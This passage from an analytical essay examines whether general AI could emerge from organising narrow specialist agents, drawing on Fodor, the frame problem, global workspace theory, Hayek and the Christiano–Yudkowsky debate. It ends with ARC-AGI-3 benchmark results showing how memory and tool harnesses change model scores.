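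The economic argument convincingly explains why specialists would survive alongside general models, but it's less convincing on how the network would become general. Common tasks have enough demand to pay for developing specialists, while a business with an unusual request will probably go back to the expensive general model. The network may then handle every request, but mainly because it includes the general model.

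Tomašev and colleagues also list advantages that AI agents have over human staff. They can exchange information very fast, and one coordinator could deal with every agent directly, without layers of management. They may also be copies of one model, which would make conflicting aims less likely. But copies share the same weaknesses, which conflicts with the need for complementary skills. Giving them different tools helps to some extent. A copy with access to a company's accounts can do things that another can't, but it doesn't reason any better.

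The transition to patchwork AGI could be gradual, or it could come suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. For example, suppose the agents already have the necessary skills and each task requires five correct decisions about which agent does what. An orchestrator that gets each decision right 60 percent of the time completes 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, of the tasks. With the same agents, an orchestrator that gets each decision right 95 percent of the time completes 77 percent.

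The calculation assumes that the skills are already there, which is what premise 3 needs to show. It also assumes that a much better orchestrator is possible, which the disappointing results from routers give some reason to doubt. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might not need a central orchestrator, because agents could look up one another's skills in a directory, borrow them or buy them on a market. Even then, somebody or something would have to recognise which skill to buy.

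Since no company would be launching a product labelled AGI, people might not notice when the network became general. The test that Tomašev and colleagues propose is whether the network routinely solves tasks that no single agent in it can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental abilities. If *N* is the set of tasks that the network does well and S₁, …, Sₙ are the sets that its agents do well alone, the test concerns the tasks in

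*N* − (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ).

They would look for this by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information.

This test is stricter than asking whether the network can do many tasks, because it doesn't count a task that the network just passes to a capable member. But its result depends on what "alone" means. Agent C can't write the financial report without a search tool, but it might be able to with one. A fair test would give the best single agent the same tools and computing budget as the whole network. The tasks should also be new, since a network could pass by repeating collaborations that its designers had already worked out.

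The test has also become harder to pass since Tomašev and colleagues wrote it. As evidence that models' skills were patchy, they noted that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Models have since completed much longer ones. As single agents improve, fewer tasks remain that only a network can do.

### Clune's objection

Premise 4 holds that engineers can build the organisation. Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that this may be the hardest part. He says most AI researchers work on one building block of intelligence at a time, such as a better form of memory or attention, and leave it to some future group to combine them. He lists dozens of blocks and calls the list very partial. Successful attempts had by then combined only about six to thirteen.

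Modules are hard to combine because they interact, and one may work well with some modules and badly with others. Two changes could each improve a system by five points but make it worse together, so testing them separately would be misleading. Thirty modules have 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three, and more than a billion possible selections. Testing each selection for an hour, one after another, would take about 120,000 years. When the system fails, engineers also have to find the cause among dozens of parts whose inner workings they may not understand.

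Drexler's model partly answers Clune's objection. Software engineers routinely build systems with thousands of parts by hiding the details of each part from the others. For example, other services can use a translation service without depending on how it produces the translation. A chain of thirty services has only 29 handoffs. Clune's building blocks are harder to separate because many are methods for building or training a single network, and they all affect what that network learns. His objection is therefore stronger against assembling a mind from mechanisms, as Minsky proposed, than against connecting commercial services. It still applies to services when one returns a result that is correct by its own standards but causes an error in the next.

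Clune proposes letting learning find the design instead. His "AI-generating algorithms" would search for good network designs, learn better ways of learning, and generate the tasks on which systems train. POET, an early example of task generation, invents obstacle courses for simulated walking robots. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for its current robots, and it tries robots from one course on the others. It can then replace a robot that is stuck on its own course with one that learned a useful skill on another.

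Clune gives two main reasons for optimism. The first is the history of computer vision, where researchers initially wrote programs by hand, then designed visual features by hand and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let networks learn the whole process, with better results. The second is that evolution, a simple process, produced general intelligence, though it needed a vast amount of computation. Clune thought this route was more likely than not to reach general AI first, but he was very uncertain and wanted researchers to pursue both routes. The success of language models since then fits the trend he described, because a single training process gave them skills that engineers once built separately. It doesn't confirm his whole proposal, since people still design much of the training.

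If Clune is right, engineers could get the organisation without designing it, and a version of premise 4 would still hold. But a search that can change the connections would probably change the parts too. The result might be a general system that contains very little of the original chess program or translator.

### Separate minds or one

One reason to expect the parts to change is that when engineers train a network as a whole, each part adjusts to what it receives from the others. The parts can also exchange large amounts of information in a code learned in training. Separate agents usually have to put their results into words or an agreed format, which loses some detail, so they may struggle to match a network trained as a whole.

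Training a group of separate agents is also harder. When the group fails, it may be unclear which agent's behaviour should change. An agent that starts to learn a new skill can disrupt its partners and lower their shared reward, and training then discourages the new behaviour.

Groups have advantages in return. Because their members are loosely connected, engineers can reassign tasks without retraining any agents, and sufficiently capable agents could reorganise themselves. People can often read the messages between agents, which is much harder with the signals inside a neural network. A good agent is also easy to copy many times, and the copies can work in parallel and share what they find.

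Most of these advantages are greatest when each member is already fairly general. If a lawyer falls ill, a colleague can take over the case, but AlphaFold can't take over from a chess program.

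## Does the organiser have to be general itself?

The four agents preparing a financial report could already do nearly all the work of estimating how many subscribers had forgotten to cancel. None of them thought of looking at replaced bank cards. An organiser that could supply such ideas would have to work out what kind of problem it faced, which skills bore on it, and whether the result answered the client's question. Premise 3 counts all of this as organisation. Critics reply that it is most of what people mean by general intelligence. Written out, their objection is a dilemma:

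1. An unfamiliar problem comes without a label, so the organiser has to make these judgements itself.
2. A simple organiser, such as a list of rules written in advance, makes them well only for the kinds of problem its designers foresaw, so the system fails on new ones.
3. An organiser that makes them well for almost any problem is already generally intelligent.

Therefore organisation either leaves the system narrow or supplies the generality itself, and "only organisation is missing" means "only general intelligence is missing".

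A general organiser would still benefit from its modules, as a person benefits from a calculator, but the system's generality would come from the organiser.

Step 3 is open to doubt, because recognising good work can be much easier than doing it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding those two factors takes longer. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist without knowing any cardiology. So an organiser might need far less ability than the system it runs. But the receptionist has general intelligence, and uses it to recognise possible heart trouble when a patient complains only of a funny feeling in one arm.

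The dilemma also assumes that a single component does the organising. Most of the replies deny this.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the classic case against a mind built entirely from specialists in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). A module, for Fodor, is above all "informationally encapsulated", meaning that it can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them.

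Fodor thought that perception and language work this way but that deciding what to believe does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he argued that forming beliefs is "isotropic" and "Quinean", and that no encapsulated system can carry out a process with those properties. He concluded that the mind's central systems, which form beliefs, are not modules.

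Belief formation is **isotropic**, meaning that any piece of knowledge could turn out to bear on any question. If a guest is an hour late for Sunday lunch, almost anything the host knows might explain it, such as a train strike, a sick child, or the clocks having gone forward overnight, even though nothing about lunch suggests that the clocks are relevant. In Fodor's own example, botany constrains astronomy in principle, if only somebody could think of the connection.

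The change of clocks and the guest having taken offence would explain the lateness equally well. But the change of clocks also explains why the oven and the phone show different times, and it doesn't require the host to revise a long-held belief that the guest is good-natured. The host can't see these advantages by comparing each explanation with the lateness alone. Belief formation is **Quinean**, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends on features of the whole set of beliefs, such as how simple it is and how much of it would have to change.

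The same difficulty arises for a collection of narrow programs. A calendar program has the information about the clocks, and a messaging program has the history of the friendship. Whatever compares the two explanations needs both pieces of information, and for the next question it might need information from a third program.

Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, objects that Fodor makes the problem look harder than it is by treating everyday thought like science. Scientists work in public, with written records, over months or centuries, while a person thinks alone for seconds or minutes. This is a fair criticism of the botany example, but less so of the late guest example, since people do make that kind of connection in everyday thought.

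A defender of modules can also drop the requirement that they be encapsulated. Carruthers allows modules to use some outside information, as long as they can't use all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Fodor's original conclusion still stands, because the central systems would then be modular only in a looser sense. In AI, modules in this looser sense are also less clearly narrow. For example, a specialised language model that can search the web is less encapsulated and less narrow than a chess program that receives only a position.

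### The frame problem

Fodor connected his argument to the "frame problem", which AI researchers had discovered in the 1960s. To reason about actions in formal logic, a program needed statements about what each action changes and also about what it leaves alone, such as that painting a box doesn't move it. With *M* actions and *N* properties, it needed almost *MN* of these extra statements, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians have more or less solved this original, technical version of the problem by formalising the rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise.

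Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how a reasoner finds what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, retell a story by Daniel Dennett about a robot that has to fetch an object from a room containing a bomb. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon. The robot pulls the wagon out without realising that this brings the bomb too. Its designers build a second robot that works out every consequence of its actions. It has just deduced that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. They then build a third robot designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still listing the ones to ignore when the bomb explodes.

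Rules about relevance don't easily solve the problem, because relevance depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot taking a cup out of a cupboard. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, and that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning. A robot could have a separate rule for each context, but it would then need to recognise the context. Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because recognising a context requires already knowing which of its features matter, and that depends on a broader context. An organiser of narrow systems faces the same regress when it tries to decide what kind of problem it has.

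Fodor wrote that a person's whole set of beliefs is far too large to search just to decide whether to take an umbrella. Shanahan and Baars think he overstated the difficulty. They point out that a computer can find an item in an ordered tree of *n* items in about log₂ *n* steps, or about 30 steps for a billion items, and that search engines routinely do similar searches. *The Frame Problem* answers that a search engine will find every page that mentions bananas and mandolins, but someone must first realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

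The answer is stronger when the relevant facts matter only in combination. The change of clocks, for example, explains the late guest only together with another fact, perhaps that the guest relies on an old wristwatch. A program that knows a million facts and can check a million possibilities a second needs one second to check each fact alone, nearly six days to check every pair, and more than 5,000 years to check every group of three. Clever indexing can cut this time enormously, but whoever designs the index has to anticipate which facts belong together.

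People don't consider every combination either. Dietrich and Fields object that Fodor's thesis assumes ideal rationality, and a machine that missed some relevant facts could still match a human. Fodor responded that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how people draw the line between relevant and irrelevant facts in roughly the right place.

Language models have since weakened the case for Fodor's pessimism about computers. They are computations, and they answer questions like the one about the late guest well enough that many people rely on them. The frame problem hasn't stopped them from picking out relevant facts in ordinary conversation. But these models are single networks trained on an enormous range of text, not encapsulated programs that somebody connected. Their success is evidence against Fodor's claim that nobody could build such a system by known methods, and mild evidence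 for his claim that it wouldn't be a collection of modules.

### Could the modules organise themselves?

In his later book, Fodor described a close version of this dilemma, which he called the input problem. If a mind consists only of specialists, something has to send each problem to the right one, and whatever does this can't itself be a specialist. Some philosophers and psychologists nevertheless hold that the mind is entirely modular, a view known as massive modularity. They need to explain how the right modules become active without a general organiser.

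H. Clark Barrett compares modules with enzymes. An enzyme floats among thousands of kinds of molecule and acts only on those that fit its shape. Similarly, perception could place its results in a shared space, and each module could respond to whatever matched its template. This works when a problem's form reveals its subject, as a chess position does. The question about forgotten subscriptions doesn't mention bank cards, so a module for bank cards would have nothing to match.

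*In Defense of Massive Modularity* (Sperber, 2001) proposes that modules compete for limited mental resources. Someone who sees a wet street normally infers that it has rained, but shouldn't do so on the first of the month, when the council washes the street. Sperber argues that no higher process has to decide this. If the date and the wet street are both in mind, the fact about street washing becomes more salient, the module that uses it gets more resources, and the person doesn't infer rain. The mind as a whole then responds to context although none of its modules does, which Sperber calls an "invisible hand" effect.

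This is a real alternative to a general organiser, but Sperber admits that it is only a vague line of investigation that Fodor hasn't ruled out. It also relies heavily on salience. Salience would solve the frame problem if it reliably brought up the useful fact in unfamiliar situations, but Sperber doesn't explain in detail how it could do that.

Carruthers proposes that language combines what different modules produce. Suppose one module produces "the toy is in the corner with a long wall on the left" and another produces "the toy is by the blue wall". Because both sentences mention the toy and a wall, the language system can merge them into "the toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left". The person then "hears" this sentence as inner speech, every module can respond to it, and the cycle repeats. AI agents that exchange written messages work in a somewhat similar way. But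 grammar allows far too many combinations, most of them useless. Carruthers therefore adds principles for choosing the best explanation and a component that generates new suppositions. He says he is sketching directions for research, since a full solution would need a working model of the human mind.

*On the input problem for massive modularity* concludes that the theory does not contradict itself, contrary to Fodor's claim, but that getting inputs to the right mechanisms is a real empirical problem and "a problem for everyone". That seems right, since a single broad network also has to apply the relevant part of what it has learned to each question. Training has already partly solved the problem for language models, while designers of a modular system would still have to solve it.

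There is little direct evidence that the human mind is massively modular. A process can have access to everything a person knows and search only a small part of it, which weakens supporters' argument that a mind has to consist of modules because no process could search all of it in time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compelling general arguments for the theory are hard to come by, and brain injuries provide little evidence for high-level modules. So the human mind, the usual example of general intelligence, isn't a secure precedent for building it out of specialists.

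### The global workspace

Bernard Baars's global workspace theory gives a more definite mechanism. Many specialist processes run at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace that can hold very little at once. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the specialists, which respond to it and compete again. Shanahan and Baars give the example of a person who looks at an inkblot and sees an elephant. A process that constantly checks for elephant shapes responds strongly to the blot and wins the competition. No central process has to test in turn for a face, a butterfly and an elephant.

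The important step for the dilemma is that each specialist judges its own relevance. In one simple version, each specialist scores its relevance and the highest score wins. The selector only has to compare scores, so it can be very simple. Engineers have built AI systems on a similar plan, called blackboard architectures, since the 1980s. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, credits Allen Newell and co-workers with first showing that a group of specialists like this could solve problems "that no single constituent could solve alone".

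Shanahan and Baars test the idea against analogy, which Fodor considered the hardest case because it connects subjects that seem unrelated. A computer model called MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen") first selects a few promising memories with a crude filter that takes little computation, then compares their structure with the current problem in detail. If each memory has its own matcher and all the matchers run at once, the comparison doesn't take longer as the number of memories grows. So finding an analogy in a very large memory is at least feasible. The search may still fail often, as it did for the students who had memorised the general's story but didn't think of it when they read about the tumour.

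If specialists rate their own relevance, the selector's job is easier, but the difficulty moves to making those ratings accurate. Suppose only one of 1,000 specialists is relevant to a given problem, and each of the others wrongly claims to be highly relevant one time in a hundred. Each problem will then attract about ten false claims and one true one. If the claims are equally strong, the selector will pick the right specialist about one time in ten. Further rounds of broadcasting could correct some of the errors, but only if other specialists can recognise them.

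Separately trained specialists have no common scale for relevance. A chess program, for example, was never trained to estimate its usefulness for a tax question. On familiar problems, engineers can adjust the scales by checking which claims of relevance proved correct. A new kind of problem has no such record, and a specialist needs some knowledge from outside its field to estimate whether it could help. Global workspace theory shows that a system doesn't need a general organiser in the middle, but it doesn't yet show that specialists can judge their own relevance while remaining narrow.

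### Prices

In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek described a working example of coordination without a coordinator. Suppose a mine closes and tin becomes scarce. People who use tin can respond to its higher price without knowing about the mine. If tin rises from $10 to $15 a kilogram, a manufacturer who can use a $12 substitute will switch to it, while one whose only substitute costs $30 will keep buying tin. The remaining tin goes to those who would find it hardest to replace, although no one has compared their needs.

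A market of AI services could allocate work in the same way, and the patchwork AGI hypothesis relies partly on this. A translation program would bid for translations, since it would lose money on chess, and nobody would have to understand every task. This is a good argument that large-scale coordination doesn't require a mind that understands the whole.

Hayek's traders were people, however. An increase in the price of tin may make a can without tin more profitable, but somebody still has to invent the can, and a manufacturer has to realise that it would work. A price exists only for something that people already buy and sell, so somebody first had to turn the client's question about forgotten subscriptions into an order for data on replaced cards. In a market of narrow programs, no trader could do that unless its designers had prepared it for the task. The success of human markets is therefore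 strong evidence that limited general thinkers can together achieve what none of them understands, but much weaker evidence that narrow programs can do the same.

### An organiser that nobody designed

The remaining way to avoid a general designer is to let a learning process find the organiser, as Clune recommends, so that nobody has to understand in advance how to break up every problem. The brain is the best example, because evolution produced general intelligence by connecting neurons that don't have it individually. Shanahan and Baars similarly argue that if the frame problem is a genuine puzzle, the human brain must contain a solution.

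So the dilemma can't show that unintelligent parts never form an intelligent whole, but its claim about what organisation would have to contain fits the brain. Nearly all of the brain's intelligence comes from how its neurons are organised, so a heap of neurons that lacks only organisation lacks general intelligence. How people obtain an organiser doesn't affect this. If a learned organiser can handle almost any new problem, learning has produced the general ability, and the chess program contributed little.

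A defender can accept this and still hope that organising is a small part of general intelligence. Perhaps a model that needs fairly little compute could learn to divide problems and judge answers while knowing little about any subject, and the specialists could supply the rest. Premise 3 would then be misleading but useful, since the missing general ability would be easier to build than a complete general system. Real routers have performed poorly, which is a reason not to assume this, but they didn't divide problems or check answers, and better training might produce better organisers.

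### Can many limited workers match one strong thinker?

AI safety researchers have debated almost the same issue. Paul Christiano proposed building a capable AI from weaker ones. Many limited workers would each handle a small part of a difficult question, a new model would learn to imitate the whole group, and copies of that model would form the next group. Factored cognition is the name for the hope that small, separate pieces of thinking can add up to strong thinking. Christiano's main aim was safety, as he hoped to increase ability without creating a system that pursued harmful goals.

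In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged this hope with an example. He imagined workers who each exist for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and are bright enough to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. The method uses second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes, without calculating the full table of them. For a network with a million parameters, that table would have a trillion entries. Yudkowsky argued that inventing the method requires a mathematical understanding of calculus, not just a loose metaphor, and that none of the workers would live long enough to gain one.

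The workers could succeed trivially by carrying out the steps of an intelligent program without understanding it, since any computation breaks down into tiny steps of reading and writing symbols. Yudkowsky compared this to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The intelligence would then be in the program, which somebody would still have to write, so this case still relies on the capable organiser in the dilemma.

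Christiano agreed that a group of this kind could do no better than one person who thought for as long as they liked. But he believed that people with only a short time each would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thought such groups could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing the method, and that the disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided up. He wanted to settle it by finding simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and running the experiments.

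Such an experiment would have to measure how much background each worker must read before contributing. If a worker has eight hours and needs *r* hours to read the background, *n* workers provide *n*(8 − *r*) hours of useful thought, as long as *r* is less than 8. A thousand workers who each need six hours of reading provide 2,000 useful hours, but if the reading takes ten hours, even a billion workers provide none. Christiano's side therefore needs the background to be divisible too, so that each worker can contribute after reading a short summary. This is plainly possible for checking a long sum. But when a new idea depends on seeing how several parts of calculus fit together, a summary may leave out the connection that somebody needed to notice.

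Neither of them was arguing about narrow programs. The workers in the example are short-lived people or imitations of people, and each can read an unfamiliar request, ask a sensible question about it and learn something new. If Christiano is right, groups of limited generalists can go far beyond what their members can do alone, but a chess program and a translation program could still be unable to take part in such a group.

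### What today's organisers are

The orchestrators in today's AI teams are usually broad language models, like the one that used Veo to make videos in the Remote Labor Index. This fits the half of the dilemma in which the generality comes from a capable organiser. The design also resembles an alternative to massive modularity that the philosopher Richard Samuels suggested, in which a few general problem-solvers have access to a library of specialised programs.

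Broad models are convenient organisers, even where a simpler one might work, because they are readily available and already understand written requests. The current use of broad models therefore doesn't prove that a narrow organiser would fail. To test this, researchers would need to replace the broad organiser with a simple one, keep the same specialists, and compare the two systems on new tasks.

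A counterexample to the dilemma would be a system that handles a wide range of held-out tasks although none of its parts, including its organiser, is general. Outsiders should choose the tasks after the designers have finished, and nobody should adjust the system between kinds of task. It would be impressive if the system completed 80 percent of the tasks while its best specialist and its organiser, each with ordinary tools, completed 5 percent alone. If the organiser completed 70 percent alone, most of the generality would already have been in the organiser.

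Even a score of 5 percent wouldn't by itself show that the organiser lacks general intelligence, because it might understand every task but lack the means to carry it out. Researchers would also have to ask it to plan unfamiliar tasks and to judge finished work. If it did both well, critics could fairly say that it was the general intelligence in the system. The clearest counterexample to the claim that an organiser must be general would be a market or workspace of narrow programs that solved new tasks even though no single component could plan or judge them.

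## Adding memory and tools to one model: results on unfamiliar games

If an AI system lacks only organisation, better organisation should make the same model far more capable. Researchers can test this by changing only the harness, the software around the model. Any difference in the score then comes from the harness or from chance. These tests all use broad language models, not narrow programs.

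Many of the best comparisons use ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games measure how quickly a player learns something new. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, defines intelligence as efficient learning.

### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game called FT09, in which clicking a tile changes its colour. The player has to discover that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours should match a reference colour. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

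The games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they require only basic ideas such as objects, shapes, gravity and creatures with goals. To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar. Narrow skills that fit one game should therefore give a player little help in others.

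Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its competition. It made the public games easier on purpose, so a score on them isn't comparable with a score on the semi-private ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, let *h* be roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and *a* the number that the AI took. The AI's score for the level is

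(min(1.15, *h*/*a*))²,

or zero if it doesn't finish. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people do gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more, with level 2 worth twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A cap also stops fast play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

Suppose a game has six levels that each take people 20 actions. An AI takes 20, 20, 40, 25 and 20 actions on the first five and never finishes the sixth. Its score for the game is

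(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 21 = 0.54,

or 54 percent.

Only moves in the game count as actions, not thinking, running code or using tools, so a harness can raise the score by helping the model plan or simulate moves before it makes them.

### A harness that worked on one game and failed on another

When the games came out, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on the semi-private set. The foundation had already paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried these harnesses on the rest, which the researchers hadn't seen. A team at Duke University built one that let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves, so that it didn't have to reread every frame. On a variant of the game TR87, this harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, BP35, the model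 scored 0 with or without the harness.

The foundation concluded that Opus 4.6 could perceive the games well enough, since the right harness made it almost perfect at one of them. That seems right. It also concluded that success with such harnesses on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. This seems too strong, because the harness also helped on TR87, which wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked on. The harness carried over to some games and not to others, and two examples are too few to tell how often it did.

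### Two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. Sol could still see a record of its past moves with brief notes, but the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

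A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 frames at once. According to *VISTA* (2026), which presents another harness, the human baselines for the 25 public games total 17,135 actions, or about 685 per game. A model that took that many actions would lose sight of the early levels long before the end of a game.

OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thoughts in the conversation, and compaction replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. This is well below 100 because the baseline for each level leaves out the people who failed it.

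OpenAI stood to gain from this result, but Chollet largely accepted the method. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use.

In September ARC Prize ran its own comparison on the semi-private games with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. Its "Provider Adapter" harness adds the two features OpenAI had used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

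| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

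Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and the most reasoning. At the no-reasoning setting there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, so the gain of 61.5 points probably came mostly from keeping a usable record of the game.

On the standard harness, Astra generally did better the more it reasoned, apart from an odd dip at low effort. It seems to have made up for some of the missing memory by thinking harder and writing good notes. The model itself supplied part of the organisation, since ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for these notes to record where things were, how they worked and which moves to make next.

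### Restoring an ability or adding one

OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. The standard harness removed that access, and the adapter restored it. Similarly, a student whose working was erased after every line of a proof would probably fail, and letting them keep it would raise their mark without teaching them any mathematics.

A harness can also add an ability that the model normally lacks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a test of AI models that generate video. Researchers gave them pairs of scenes that started with the same picture and action but should have ended differently because of a hidden fact. Given only the rules, the best of 11 models got both endings right in 32 percent of pairs. Telling one model which endings to produce raised its score to 64 percent. With a harness that kept track of the hidden facts, the same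 model reached 92 percent. The harness added something the model couldn't do reliably even when it had the answers, although somebody had to specify the rules first.

The ability to run code is a similar addition. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, another harness from the Duke team, which let it run programs to make exact calculations. Astra still decided what to calculate. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, and it used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

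Memory counts as organisation, so Astra's rise from 62.7 to 99.9 percent fits premise 3, the claim that only organisation is missing. But this is an easy case, because nobody had to discover how to organise the model. OpenAI had already trained it to work with memory, and the test had removed that memory. The human testers kept their memories between moves, so the adapter also brings the model closer to their conditions in this respect. PRO-LONG goes beyond those conditions, because the testers had no computer to run code on.

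### Harnesses that people built for these games

Some harnesses do much more than restore memory. Tycho, which Lehmann helped to develop, keeps a structured history of the game and has the model write programs that describe how the game works. VISTA keeps every frame available. *Schema* (2026) presents a third harness, in which the model also discovers the rules by writing programs. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public games show how much such differences can affect performance.

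| Harness | Sol's score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3 |
| Schema | 91.8 to 96.7, depending on reasoning effort |
| VISTA | 99.0 |
| Tycho | 100 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 100 with Tycho, with VISTA and with AVO, a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia. With VISTA, it finished the public games in 7,302 actions, fewer than half of the 17,135 in the human baselines. Those games included BP35, where the Duke harness had not helped Opus 4.6. The older GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 percent on the semi-private games in March, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that it scored 100 on several public games when it worked as a coding agent.

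This result is the best evidence for premise 3 from these games. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 100 without any change to its weights, so some arrangement makes Sol excellent at all 25 games, and engineers found it within months.

But the engineers could study the games. Lehmann and Vahdati report that Tycho's developers built it using five of the public games and chose among versions using the whole public set. The foundation had warned about this and, to demonstrate the problem, published a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human moves. Tycho and VISTA achieve far more than that harness because they make the model play. Even so, some of their design choices may suit these 25 games better than they would suit others.

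TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia's harness took Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. The comparison probably overstates the gain, because the 30.2 percent is from the semi-private games and the perfect score is from the public ones. Running the harnesses unchanged on the semi-private games would help to show how much they improve scores there.

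It is also unclear how far the results depend on knowledge of particular games. Lehmann and Vahdati point out that the strongest harnesses all keep a complete record of play. If the harnesses succeed mostly because of this record, they should help with new games too, because any game produces one. They won't if their success comes mostly from strategies tuned to the public games.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tests memory separately from the rest of the harness, using a method that automatically improves the harness while the model stays fixed. On the public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a simpler refinement method, 59.3 when only the memory could evolve, and 77.5 when skills and tools could evolve as well. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. For both models, adding skills and tools raised scores at least as much as adding memory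 did.

The full harness raised both models' scores by about 80 percent, which meant 34 points for Opus 4.8 and 17 for Terra. Results from two models are only a hint, but they suggest that organisation improves a model's performance in proportion to what it can already do, in which case it would help weak parts least.

### How much depends on the model

Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed also makes a large difference. On the semi-private games with the standard harness, the best score in March 2026 was 0.5 percent. It rose to 7.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent with Claude Opus 5 in July, then to 62.7 percent with GPT-6 Astra in September. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. Mowshowitz gives 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* lists 81 percent for it at extra-high effort. None of these models had special tools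 for the games or a designer's advice on how to play them.

The two settings lead to the same conclusion. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3 percent and Astra scored at least 96.7 percent. The comparison isn't exact because Sol played the public games and Astra played the semi-private ones. But the semi-private games are harder, and Sol did worse on them with the official harness, so testing both on the same games would probably show a larger gap.

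If Sol had lacked only memory, the two settings should have brought it close to Astra. A defender of premise 3 can reply that Sol still lacked other organisation, which Tycho and VISTA supplied. That reply is fair for the public games, but it also means that a weaker model needed an elaborate harness to do what a stronger one did with two general settings, on games that nobody had, in effect, prepared it for.

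Scores near 100 can hide differences between models and between levels of reasoning effort. In Schema, Opus 4.8 scored 86.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2. This modest gap may understate the difference between the models, because Fable 5 had almost no room to score higher. Astra's reasoning effort seems to stop mattering with the adapter, perhaps only because the games had become too easy to show a difference.

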